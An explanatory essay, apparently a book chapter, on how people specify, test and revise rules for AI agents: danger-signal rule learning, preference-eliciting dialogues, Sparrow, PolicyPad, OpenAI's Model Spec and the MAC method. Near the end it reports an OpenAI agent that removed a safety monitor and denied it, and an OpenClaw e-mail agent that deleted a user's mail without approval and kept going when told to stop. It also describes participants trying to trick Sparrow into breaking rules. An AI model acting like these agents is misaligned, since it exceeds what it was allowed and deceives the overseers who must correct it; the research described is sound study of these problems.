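A person may know that something was dangerous without being able to explain why. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) has a language model work out the explanation. The model plans a series of moves in a small grid world and is then told its score and which steps were dangerous. After three attempts, it rewrites its list of at most ten rules and tries again. Its weights never change, and only the list carries over between rounds.

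In one of the five grids, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it straight down is quickest and earns a visible score of 45, but it leaves the box in a corner, where nobody can retrieve it. A hidden score that accounts for this gives the plan 35. Going round and pushing the box sideways earns 43 on both scores. The model is given only the visible score and the warnings.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models tested, had a median of zero warnings in all five grids by the third round. When the model rewrote its rules without warnings, the rules could get worse. In the box puzzle, one of its rules was "Never move away from the goal's direction", which excludes the safe detour. In a boat race, the model began with the safe strategy, but by the third round its median hidden score was −10 out of a possible 20.

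With warnings, the model wrote that the box's square was dangerous to enter from the north and safe from the west. Gallego sees this as correct reasoning about the hazard. It is correct for that map, where a push from the north sends the box into a corner. If the walls were on the other side, an agent following the same rule could enter from the dangerous direction. The rule leaves out the actual reason for the danger, which is that a box in a corner can never come out.

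Another grid has a button that disables the mechanism for interrupting the agent. The model learned to avoid the button, but its rule describes the square as a hazard and doesn't mention interruption. An agent that relied on this rule would have no reason to leave a differently labelled off switch alone.

A person reviewing such a list must therefore check whether each rule gives the right reason, even if the agent has behaved faultlessly. She can test this by moving the walls or relabelling the button and asking for a new plan. Missing rules are harder to find. Gallego notes that the list covers only failures the agent has experienced, so a list of sensible rules may still omit a hazard.

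Even when half of all safe steps triggered a false warning, the hidden score fell by only 15 per cent on average, though by 59 per cent in the worst grid. Gallego did not test missed warnings but expects them to do more damage, because they leave blind spots. In these experiments, a program with access to the hidden score gave the warnings. Human reviewers would probably miss some, especially when the harm comes later, as in the driving game Mandel and colleagues used.

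## A dialogue that helps people work out what they value

In Gallego's grid worlds, a hidden score determined which steps were dangerous, so every warning was either right or wrong. No such score exists for whether a robot is behaving respectfully. Most people have never had to decide whether a robot that enters a neighbour's land to pick up litter is helpful or intrusive, so they need to form a view before they can give the robot a rule.

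People often form a preference while answering a question, instead of retrieving one they already had. Psychologists call this preference construction. Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 article on eliciting values is subtitled "Is there anything in there?" According to *DimSteer* (2026), a paper about a writing tool, Paul Slovic argued that the options and trade-offs people meet shape their preferences. The tool relies on preferences being easier to recognise than to recall. A writer may not think to ask for a less deferential message, but may realise that she wants one when the tool offers it.

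A question can help someone work out what they value, but it can also suggest the answer. Values are also hard to put into words. Some people can recognise good conduct but can't say what makes it good, and two people who can both explain their values may mean different things by "respect".

### Letting a language model ask

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced generative active task elicitation, in which a language model interviews a person and then uses the transcript to predict her decisions. Earlier "active learning" programs could only pick examples from a fixed collection for the person to label. A language model can make up new examples or ask about general principles, and the person can answer in her own words.

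In each interview, GPT-4 gave the person invented cases to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions. The topics were which online articles a person would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid e-mail address. The 388 participants each spent five minutes with one method and then judged new cases. For comparison, some wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of being interviewed, and others labelled articles. The interviews led to better predictions of people's judgments than the paragraphs did in six of ten comparisons, and people generally found them no more demanding than writing. The advantages over other methods were statistically significant only for articles and e-mail addresses.

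For e-mail addresses, predictions were slightly worse with participants' paragraphs than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". The participant probably meant the rule but hadn't thought of university addresses.

Li and colleagues describe the aim as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\, C(s) + \beta\, A(f, \hat f(s))\big].$$

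$s$ is the specification that the interview produces, $C(s)$ is the time and effort it takes, $f$ is the person's own decisions, and $\hat f(s)$ is the model's predictions of them. $A$ measures how far the predictions differ from the decisions, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the weights on the two terms. The formula treats $f$ as fixed, much as the human in an assistance game is assumed to know what she wants already. But if the person forms her preferences during the interview, $f$ depends on the questions. The interviewer can then reduce $A$ either by learning what she thinks or by leading her to think what the model would have predicted anyway.

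### Criticising a robot farmer

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system built for people who have not yet worked out what they value. In this system, called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a language model talks with a person about how an agent behaves, and the conversation then serves as the reward function.

The main example is a simulated farm of 36 squares, divided into four orchards with one owner each. A blue agent earns a reward for picking apples and nothing for collecting garbage. Two of its three neighbours stand still and the other moves around. The person has to explain what it would mean for the blue agent to act respectfully.

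The system starts with a "preference construction loop". An earlier and longer account, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), describes a pool of more than 1,000 trajectories. A program turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, groups similar lists into clusters, and picks the trajectory nearest the centre of each cluster. This shows the person a few different kinds of behaviour instead of near-copies. She says whether the agent acts respectfully in each and explains why in one to three sentences.

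The language model then guesses which criteria she is using and suggests others. In one example, it guesses that she cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests she could also consider whether it helps to pick up garbage and whether it steals apples. She says whether the guess is right and whether the other criteria matter to her. If her view has changed, she can judge the same examples again.

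The guess helps the system generalise, because it can better predict what someone will think of a new trajectory if it knows that she objects to trespassing than if it knows only that she disliked one walk. The alternatives can introduce conduct missing from the examples, such as theft.

Next comes an "uncertainty reduction loop", which uses a separate pool of trajectories. For each trajectory $\tau$, the language model reads the conversation and gives probabilities for the labels "respectful" and "disrespectful". The system calculates its uncertainty as

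$$U(\tau) = 1 - \big|\,p(\text{aligned}\mid\tau) - p(\text{misaligned}\mid\tau)\,\big|.$$

Suppose the agent stays at home picking its own apples in one trajectory, and the model gives probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03. Then $U = 1 - 0.94 = 0.06$. In another, the agent enters a neighbour's orchard, removes some garbage and leaves. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, $U = 1 - 0.10 = 0.90$, so the system asks the person about this trajectory. It adds their explanation to the conversation, recalculates $U$ for the pool, and keeps asking until the highest $U$ falls below a threshold.

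$U$ measures the model's confidence rather than its accuracy, so if the model is wrongly certain that this person objects to all trespassing, the system will never ask her about the helpful visitor. The method may also favour cases she finds difficult, where her answer is most likely to depend on the wording of the question.

The finished reward is 1 if the model assigns a higher probability to "respectful" than to "disrespectful", and 0 otherwise. The model evaluates a whole trajectory, rather than a single step as a Markov reward does, so it can apply criteria about order, such as collecting garbage before picking apples. Anyone can read the conversation, but they can't use it to calculate how the model will score a new trajectory, as they could with a written formula.

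### Twelve meanings of "respectful"

Blair and colleagues tested the farm with 21 people at the University of Waterloo, more than half of whom were unfamiliar with reinforcement learning. The conversations averaged 16 minutes, with at most one round of each loop. Everyone then labelled the same 50 trajectories and gave a short interview.

The participants used twelve criteria between them. Staying in one's own orchard was the most common, but some people considered how long the agent stayed in someone else's, whether the owner was away, or whether the other agent had trespassed first. One participant used a single criterion and three used seven. Only two participants used the same set.

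The study measured agreement between participants with Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e},$$

where $\bar P$ is the average share of pairs of people who give the same label and $\bar P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.336. If chance agreement were 50 per cent, this would mean that two people agreed about 67 per cent of the time.

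Some of the disagreement could come from people whose answers change from day to day. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) checked for this kind of inconsistency by asking participants the same questions about which patient should receive a kidney in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. The farm study didn't repeat its questions, but it had other evidence that people's standards differed. A small neural network trained on 30 labels from each participant, 630 in all, achieved a balanced accuracy of 48 per cent. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Networks trained on only one person's 30 labels averaged 59 per cent when predicting that person's other labels.

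The reward models built from the conversations reached 68 per cent after only four examples per person, compared with 59 per cent for a version without reflection. The 95 per cent interval for the improvement was 5 to 13 points. Blair and colleagues credit structured reflection, but the full system also had more information. In both published accounts, the version without reflection lacked the discussion of criteria. According to the 2024 account, it used only the explanations people gave before they saw the model's guess, while the 2025 paper says it also had the examples chosen for uncertainty. A fairer comparison would have given people the same amount of time to explain more examples.

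Nobody trained an agent on these rewards. A reward model that is right 68 per cent of the time could train an agent badly, because the agent might learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Blair and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained agents were about as accurate as their reward models, and they expect better language models to improve the results. The 2025 paper names GPT-3.5 as its language model, so current models would probably interpret the conversations better.

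### Thirty labels against a conversation

In the other study, nine people judged dilemmas from the Moral Machine, in which a self-driving car must stay on course or swerve, harming different people or animals depending on the choice. Their views were more alike, with a kappa of 0.460. Eight considered the number of deaths, and eight considered whether pedestrians were obeying the law. The reward models reached 65 per cent accuracy with reflection and 53 per cent without it. The interval for the improvement was wide, from 4 to 27 points ($p = 0.05$), because there were so few participants.

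However, a simple network reached 79 per cent when trained on 30 of a person's own labels, and 77 per cent when trained on everybody's labels. The dialogue used only six examples per person, but it took more than 18 minutes. Participants labelled 50 dilemmas in just under 12 minutes, so labelling 30 would take about seven. Someone who wanted the car to follow her judgement would have done better to label 30 cases than to have the conversation.

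The network had an advantage because someone had already decided which facts about each dilemma might matter and encoded them as 26 numbers. When the networks had to learn from pictures instead, the personal ones scored only 67 per cent, about the same as the conversation, though the shared one reached 77. On the farm, where the network received a map of positions, it did worse with 30 labels than the conversation did. The dialogue therefore seems most useful when nobody has listed the relevant features and people disagree too much to share their labels.

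Labels also suit judgements that people can't explain. One participant decided three or four of the hardest dilemmas by "first instinct" or "vibes". A label records such a decision without requiring a reason. People who are asked for reasons may make them up afterwards, and the language model would then apply those reasons to other cases.

### Simulated people with fixed tastes

Several newer systems choose their questions more carefully, but most of the tests used simulated people. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask about film tastes. They took complete profiles and deleted one piece of information at a time, from the most specific to the most general. The model learned to ask for the missing pieces in reverse order, starting with genres and moving on to details such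 as directors. On a measure of word overlap, the profiles it recovered scored 0.68, up from 0.40 before training. Another language model played the user and looked up every answer in the original profile.

Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, use expected information gain to choose questions for investors. The system keeps a probability for each possible ranking $\sigma$ of the available portfolios. In simplified form, the value of a question $q$ is

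$$\text{gain}(q) = H(\sigma) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(\sigma \mid q, y)\big],$$

where $y$ is the answer and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With four equally likely rankings, $H$ is 2 bits. A question whose answer always eliminates two of them gains 1 bit, while one that separates a single ranking from the other three gains about 0.81. The measure $U$ looks only at how undecided the model is about one case. Information gain also considers how much the answer would reveal about the rest.

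In tests with five invented investors, the recommended portfolio's shortfall from the best one fell from 0.278 after one question to 0.038 after five. For two of the investors, further questions made the recommendations less stable. Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, by Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), turns the answers into a short list of written rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold." A person can check this list more easily than a long transcript. The main tests used a simulated user told never to invent preferences outside a fixed profile, which rules out preference construction. In a study with 30 people, the system chose correctly in 84 per cent of familiar kitchen situations, compared with 70 per cent for Li and colleagues' method. On unfamiliar tasks, the scores were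 87 and 85 per cent. This study also used a fixed preference profile, so that changes of mind would not affect the comparison.

The system accepts a new rule only if the rule does not reduce accuracy on decisions it has already processed. This protects the list from a single confused answer. But if a person has changed her mind, her new rule may fail the test because it contradicts her old choices. Hyk and Saisubramanian say they assume stable preferences. Testing with a simulated user whose profile is fixed can show whether a system asks efficient questions, but not whether the questions change what people want.

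### Reflection or steering?

At least five participants in the farm study said in interviews that the system's suggestions had led them to clarify or revise their definitions of respect, and seven went back to judge the first examples again. Another participant considered the suggestions but kept the same view.

This may have been reflection. When the system mentioned garbage, a person who had thought only about boundaries might have realised that clearing up a neighbour's orchard is considerate. A friend who mentions something relevant to a decision does much the same, and few people would call that manipulation. Blair and colleagues cite consumer research in which people reported their preferences more accurately after reflecting on them. In the driving study, only one of the nine participants went back to revise, yet the conversation still improved predictions, perhaps by helping the others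 explain views they already held.

The dialogue may also have steered participants. The language model chose which alternatives to mention, and a participant could have adopted one because it sounded thoughtful or because the system seemed to expect it. The improvement in accuracy doesn't count against this, because participants labelled the test cases after the conversation. Suppose someone starts out caring only about trespassing, accepts the suggestion about garbage, and labels the test cases accordingly. The full reward model receives that exchange as input, so it can predict her new labels better than the version without reflection, which receives only her original explanation. The result would be the same if the suggestion had been arbitrary, as long as she adopted it.

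Li and colleagues looked for this kind of influence and did not find it. People the model had interviewed answered "yes" to the test questions about as often as people who had written a paragraph. But the comparison was between groups, so it would miss interview questions that pushed some people toward "yes" and others toward "no".

More direct evidence comes from *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), which asked 200 American adults to write advice about real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. Most participants first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or promote any values. A control group read a fixed text of considerations written by AI.

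Afterwards, people who had talked with a model gave personal interests more weight relative to social ones on a values questionnaire. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with the control group, depending on the model. It had disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI. The conversations took several minutes longer than reading the text, so extra time to think could explain part of the effect. Participants' opinions of the models did not predict who shifted, which suggests asking users whether they trust a system is a poor way to detect its influence.

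A temporary shift in priorities may matter little to someone who wants advice about a job. It matters more when a system records her values during the conversation and uses them as a reward to train an agent, because the agent will keep acting on them after her priorities return to normal.

Asking her to approve the result may not protect her enough. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant. Those who first answered two clarifying questions felt better understood but spent less time checking the assistant's recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wants to install a lock herself, follow her preference,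 and still miss the one-week deadline for installing it.

It is not always bad for a dialogue to influence what people say they value. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen and Tielman, 2023) proposes dialogues for agents that help people change their behaviour, where what someone does now is a poor guide to what she wants to do. In the farm dialogue, however, a different list of equally reasonable suggestions might have left the same person with a different definition of respect. The dialogue probably helped some participants work out what they value and swayed others with its suggestions, but we cannot tell from the studies how many were in each group.

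### Telling the two apart

A better experiment would have people label trajectories before any conversation, then randomly assign them to different suggestions. One group might hear a suggestion about garbage and another a suggestion about the time spent in other orchards. A third would spend the same amount of time answering an open question about what else matters to them. Everyone would then label more trajectories, immediately and again two weeks later. Rahman and colleagues likewise recommend measuring values before the interaction, eliciting them independently of it, or reassessing them after a delay.

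If the groups' labels differed straight after the conversation, the suggestions could have steered people or usefully reminded them of things they cared about. To tell which, the researchers would next need to show everyone both lists of suggestions and ask for new labels. If the suggestions had only been reminders, the groups' labels should become similar, since everyone would have considered the same criteria. If each group still gave extra weight to the suggestions it had heard first, that would be evidence of steering.

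The delayed labels would add information but would not be enough to answer the question alone, since people can forget a good reason and remember a planted one. Including a suggestion unrelated to respect, such as whether the agent turns left more often than right, would also help, because people who adopted it would probably be going along with the system. Some trajectories should appear twice within each session to measure how often people contradict themselves without any prompting.

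The researchers could then build a reward model from each conversation and count how often the groups' models disagree about the same trajectories. This would show how much the choice of suggestions affects the behavior an agent would learn. If the effect is large, designers could show everyone the same broad list in random order, perhaps starting with the twelve criteria from the farm study. But some of those criteria may have come from the language model's suggestions.

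## Experts writing and testing rules for a language model

In the farm study, each person defined "respectful" for one imaginary agent. A language model answers millions of people, so its developer needs one set of written rules that suits all of them and a way to check whether the model follows those rules.

### Trying to break one rule at a time

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2022) made an early attempt with a dialogue model called Sparrow. It had 23 rules in ordinary language, including bans on making threats and on claiming to be a person. The researchers asked participants to trick the model into breaking a particular rule, then asked whether it had done so. People can answer that question more consistently than they can judge whether a reply was good overall, and a "yes" identifies which rule the model broke.

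A second network, the rule model, was trained on the verdicts. It takes a conversation and the text of a rule as input and estimates the probability that the reply broke the rule. Because the rule is part of the input, one network can cover all 23 rules. Sparrow's reward combined these estimates with people's general preferences between replies, which made every rule a soft constraint.

Participants who tried to trick the trained Sparrow model into breaking a rule succeeded 8 per cent of the time. The original dialogue model broke rules roughly three times as often. If each attempt had an independent 8 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.92^{10}$, or about 57 per cent. Users who aren't trying to cause a violation would presumably see fewer.

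Sparrow's participants tested rules that other people had chosen. In specialised fields, the people who know what a good rule would be are often not the ones who build the model.

### Nineteen workshops and a spreadsheet

In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) first observed how experts draft rules for a language model. From January to April 2024, OpenAI and a group of outside researchers held 19 online workshops with nine experts in clinical mental health. The experts sorted example user messages into categories, proposed rules in a shared spreadsheet, merged similar rules and voted on them.

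The experts could not see what their rules did. For instance, they barred the model from playing down a user's feelings. Clinicians can sometimes do this helpfully, but the experts thought a model would find it hard to tell when. No model in the workshop was given the rule, so its effect went untested. One expert warned that a rule that seems good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". Asking a chatbot how it would respond to the rule would have been a poor substitute for a test, since models are bad at predicting their own behaviour.

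The experts also spent a lot of time on wording, though the facilitators thought a language model could polish most of it later. Discussion became more productive when the experts had a conversation in front of them. After reading a message about "dark thoughts", one expert wanted the model to ask how severe the thoughts were and how long they had lasted. Another suggested asking the user to rate how safe they felt from zero to ten, and a third wanted to know how much the user could afford to pay for therapy.

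### A shared draft and a private panel

Feng and colleagues built PolicyPad so that experts could test rules on a language model while writing them. It looks like an online document that several people can edit at once. Beside the document, each person has a private panel of scenarios, which are short conversations between a user and a chatbot. PolicyPad puts the current draft into the instructions of the model, Llama 3.3 70B. An expert can change a sentence, press a button and read the model's new reply to the same user. She can also continue the conversation to see whether the rule still works a few turns later.

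Saving the draft regenerates the latest reply in every scenario, so the group can notice when a rule written for one scenario has made the reply in another worse. The group can keep untested ideas in a "drafting block" that the model ignores. The researchers chose Llama because it had only basic safeguards trained into it, whereas a commercial chatbot would already have been trained to follow its company's rules.

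Experts can also write a rule indirectly, by editing a reply together in the shared document until they like it. Another language model, o4-mini, then analyses their edits alongside the existing rules and suggests a rule that would produce replies more like the edited one. One lawyer objected to a reply in which the model judged whether a legal risk was worth taking. If her group deleted that judgement, o4-mini might suggest a rule telling the model to describe the risks and leave the decision to the user. But the same deletion would also fit a narrow rule about lawsuits or a broad ban on opinions, so someone has to check whether the suggested rule is too narrow or too broad.

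In the tests, the groups accepted every suggestion. One expert liked the suggestions even when they "weren't necessarily dead on", because they gave the group ideas for other rules. The suggestions may have been good, but the groups had only 25 minutes and may not have wanted to spend time disputing them.

### A rule and its exception

One mental-health group started with a PolicyPad prompt to draw on professional practice, which led them to motivational interviewing. In this counselling technique, the therapist asks open questions and reflects the client's words back to help the client find their own reasons to change. The group put parts of the technique into a rule, including an instruction to repeat or paraphrase what the user says.

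They then discussed when therapists must break confidentiality and listed situations such as immediate risk of harm, suicidal thoughts and self-injury. For those situations, they added an instruction to "avoid using MI", their abbreviation for the technique.

Suppose a user writes that he no longer sees any point in going on. Under the original rule, the model might reflect this back to him and wait for him to say more. The exception forbids this but doesn't specify an alternative. Another group wrote a rule that would fill this gap by having the model give details of crisis services "succinctly and without much additional text".

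The exception could still be clearer. "Suicidal thoughts" could apply to someone in danger now or to someone describing thoughts from ten years ago, who might benefit from being heard. The group noticed that the facilitator needed some of its terms explained, and added definitions and examples to its criteria for a good rule. Testing the exception on both cases would probably reveal the ambiguity in "suicidal thoughts" faster than rereading it.

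### What counted as a new rule

Ten experts in mental health and twelve in law took part in the evaluation, in eight groups of two to four. Five of the experts had attended the earlier workshops. Each group drafted rules once with PolicyPad and once with a simpler tool, spending 25 minutes on each. The simpler tool had the same shared document and the same model in a side panel, but no built-in scenarios, suggested rules or criteria for good rules. One draft concerned the model's tone and the other its firm limits. The researchers varied the order of the tools and which tool was used for which task.

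To judge novelty, the researchers compared each rule with OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and principles from earlier workshops with lawyers. GPT-4.1 assessed each rule using three definitions of novelty, and only rules that passed all three remained under consideration. Two researchers then made the final decision, with relevant passages from the existing documents for reference. Their initial agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.41. They settled most differences through discussion and counted the two unresolved cases as not new.

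| | PolicyPad | Simpler tool |
|---|---|---|
| New rules | 40 | 10 |
| Share of all rules written | 51.9% | 18.2% |
| Other experts' typical rating, out of 5 | 4 | 4 |

The shares imply totals of about 77 and 55 rules. Many of the new rules told the model when to refer someone to a professional. One group of lawyers wanted it to answer "what can I do" questions but leave "what should I do" to a lawyer. Other rules set out procedures, such as explaining early that the conversation is not confidential and then asking whether the user has questions about that. Others required the model to gather facts before helping, such as which jurisdiction the user lives in.

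This is a large difference, but the scenarios and the private panel may not explain all of it. PolicyPad displayed a request for insights from professional practice, and the simpler tool did not. Rules based on professional practice are likely to be new compared with general documents that hardly cover it, so adding that one sentence to the simpler tool might have reduced the difference. Some of the new rules may also have come from o4-mini, because the count includes its suggestions. The 40 new rules came from only eight groups, so they are not 40 independent successes.

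A new rule can also be bad. One group wanted the model to withhold help if it could not obtain essential details such as the date of an offence and the user's legal status. That could prevent careless advice, but it could also leave a frightened person without help because he was reluctant to type those details into a chatbot. Experts from other groups rated how well the rules covered important considerations and how much they, as experts, agreed with them. Ratings were high for the rules written with each tool and did not differ significantly. This is reassuring about the extra rules, but it is not evidence that PolicyPad improved the drafts.

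Nobody trained a model on the drafts or counted how often Llama followed them. The experts saw improvements, and one lawyer said everything her group had discussed was "being implemented". But they were reading replies to scenarios they had used while writing the rules, and they knew what each rule was meant to do. A better test would use new conversations and ask other clinicians to compare replies with and without the rules, not knowing which were which. People could also try to make the model break each rule, as they did with Sparrow, to measure how often it does.

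### How written rules reach a model

PolicyPad puts its rules in the model's input, where people can inspect and change them without retraining the model, as Thareja, Gupta and colleagues point out in *MAC* (2026).

A developer can also use the rules in training. Human raters can consult them when they compare replies. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a language model reads two replies and a principle and picks the reply that fits the principle better, and these choices supply the reward. OpenAI's raters and testers use the Model Spec as a guide, and its models also learn from the text directly.

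When training relies on comparisons, the model learns from a judge's interpretation of the rule. If two judges read "avoid using MI" differently, they reward opposite replies to the same user, which makes the training signal inconsistent. A rule that works in PolicyPad's panel, where Llama receives the exact wording, may therefore work less well as training material. Feng and colleagues see their drafts as rough prototypes for use before a developer commits to expensive training, and they leave turning them into finished rules to later work.

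### Room for judgement

However many rules experts write, users will raise situations the rules don't cover. OpenAI has responded by making its rulebook less like a list of commands. The *Model Spec* (2025) begins with an overview, and the rest is mostly "direct instructions to the model". *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier edition, with a section meant to cover every reason for refusing a request and guidance on details such as when to use bullet points.

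Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the rulebook's 29 October 2026 edition removes most of the style rules. It organises what remains under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. Newsroom America reports a new subsection on using earlier conversations and stored memories to work out what someone wants.

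*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows how OpenAI limits a model's freedom to interpret instructions. In the new edition of the spec, OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions "only literally" fails in cases its users did not anticipate, but it also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. If a user asks the model to send an angry email, it can point out that he might regret it, but it must not act as if he has already changed his mind just because it predicts he will. OpenAI says the same approach should apply to its own instructions, including those in the spec.

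In an assistance game, an instruction is only evidence of what someone wants. An assistant that is confident enough about what the user wants could therefore leave an e-mail in the drafts folder after being told to send it, if it concludes that this helps the user. Under OpenAI's approach, the model can use the same evidence to decide what to say to the user, but the user still decides whether to send the e-mail.

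Mowshowitz considers the new edition similar in substance to the old one, with the ranking of instructions basically unchanged. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method for inferring the weights of norms likewise needed examples in which the norms conflict. An example about an angry e-mail would teach more if sending the e-mail might also get the user's colleague fired.

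Judgement also makes violations harder to count. A participant could tell whether Sparrow had made a threat, but two reasonable people may disagree about whether a reply showed "care". Rewriting the document doesn't by itself change the model either. Constantin reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models still fall short of the Spec and is trying other ways to train them on the values. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

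### Vague rules and conflicting ones

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Jifan Zhang, Henry Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for flaws in written rules. They generated scenarios in which a model had to favor one legitimate principle over another, and gave them to twelve leading models from four companies. The models' responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. Strong divergence was a good predictor of problems in the written rules, such as contradictory or ambiguous principles.

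Divergence is easy to measure because nobody has to know the right answer first. It can also arise when the companies want different things, so a person still has to read the relevant passages. If every model misapplies a rule in the same way, their responses will match and the method will miss the problem.

The mental health experts who used PolicyPad regarded empathetic replies as essential, while the lawyers thought them undesirable in legal settings. Each view makes sense in its own field, but a parent about to lose custody of a child may ask a legal question while in great distress. A model given both sets of rules would need another rule to determine which applied.

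The mental-health groups also debated whether the model should act like a therapist, and some accepted it as a stopgap for people on long waiting lists. Lawyers disagreed about whether it should recommend actions, though lawyers in an earlier study had unanimously said it should not. Two groups questioned whether lawyers' professional rules should apply to software. One participant said that if those rules applied, the model could not "even begin to suggest answers".

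Within groups, people seldom challenged one another, perhaps out of politeness towards new colleagues. They may therefore disagree about a draft that nobody objected to, and the disagreement may surface only when raters have to apply it. Feng and colleagues suggest bringing groups back to work on scenarios written for the disputed points. Clinicians who disagree about "acting like a therapist" may well agree about what the model should say to a particular person.

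### Asking the public

Clinicians know why paraphrasing can be the wrong response to someone at risk, but they have no special authority over how much a chatbot should flatter people or whether it should take sides in politics. All but two of PolicyPad's experts worked in the United States, whose confidentiality laws don't apply to most of the world's users.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that more than 1,000 users gave feedback on a 2025 edition in a pilot study. In August 2025, OpenAI published *Collective alignment*, a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they disagreed. With the October 2026 edition, OpenAI again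 asked the public where they disagree.

In these consultations, the company writes the document first and decides which objections to accept. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) gave the public a larger role. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, and the researchers trained a model on the resulting principles. That model showed less bias across nine social dimensions than a model trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. This is some evidence, which the PolicyPad study could not provide, that rules from outside a company can improve a trained model.

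Votes record how many people support a principle but not what they would do when it conflicts with another principle. Feng and colleagues propose many small assemblies that discuss scenarios in parallel, and software that combines their conclusions. Members would probably contribute more by judging replies than by writing finished rules, because the workers who wrote hint rules for the arithmetic game allowed many unsafe cases.

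### A program that revises the rules

Once people have judged enough examples, a program can try to write the rules for them. Thareja and colleagues developed a method called MAC that does this for marking private information in documents. It starts with an empty list of rules and learns them from documents in which the private phrases are already labelled.

A language model applies the current rules to a batch of eight documents, and a program compares its marks with the labels. A second model looks at the errors and decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule. Two others draft the additions and edits. The first model then repeats the batch with the revised list. If $C$ is the old list, $C'$ the revised one and $\mu_B$ the score on batch $B$, MAC accepts the revision only when

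$$\mu_B(C') > \mu_B(C).$$

If the score does not improve, MAC retries a limited number of times and then keeps the old list. It also periodically tests the list on 16 other documents and, at the end, returns the version that did best on them.

The score is F1, which combines precision with recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

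Suppose a document contains ten private phrases, and the model marks twelve phrases, six of them correctly. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is about 0.55. Only exact matches count, so marking "August 2003" instead of "22 August 2003" adds both a false mark and a missed phrase.

The largest model tested with MAC scored 67.3 out of 100 on legal documents, compared with 57.3 for the best ready-made tagging program. The scores were 45.5 and 44.7 on financial documents, and 26.7 and 12.0 on medical ones. Each test set had only 16 documents, so the financial result is practically a tie. MAC also beat two other automatic methods of improving a model's instructions in eight of nine comparisons, and did about as well as fine-tuning. It wasn't compared with rules drafted by experts, so the results don't show whether it would beat a group of clinicians using PolicyPad.

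Some of the learned rules are easy to read but questionable. One medical rule is to mark subtypes of heart failure, such as "diastolic heart failure", when they appear in a patient's history, but not a general condition without a subtype or detailed description. Most patients would consider a heart failure diagnosis private whether or not it named the subtype. The rule presumably reflects how people labelled that collection, and it can raise the score without being a sensible privacy rule. A clinician could spot this problem by reading the list of rules, but would find it harder to spot in a fine-tuned network.

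MAC and PolicyPad both turn corrections into proposed rules. As a safeguard, MAC rejects any proposal that fails to improve the score, while PolicyPad leaves the decision to experts, who accepted every proposal. Combining the two methods would be fairly simple. Clinicians could mark a few hundred replies as acceptable or not, and a program could draft rules and discard those that didn't help on replies it had not yet seen. The clinicians would then read the remaining rules.

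MAC can learn from experts' labels only if the experts can agree on them. It can find better wording for a distinction the labels already make, but if clinicians disagreed about whether a chatbot should act like a therapist, their labels wouldn't give it a consistent distinction to learn.

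## An e-mail agent that lost its instruction

A rule that exists only in the text a language model reads, as PolicyPad's rules do, can disappear from that text. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs a language model as a personal assistant on the user's own computer. She asked it to suggest which e-mails in her inbox to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting e-mails without her approval and continued when she told it to stop. Yue's explanation for the deletions was that her instruction had disappeared from the text the model was reading.

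### From the test inbox to the real one

The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and Yue had come to trust it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then told the agent to check her real inbox too.

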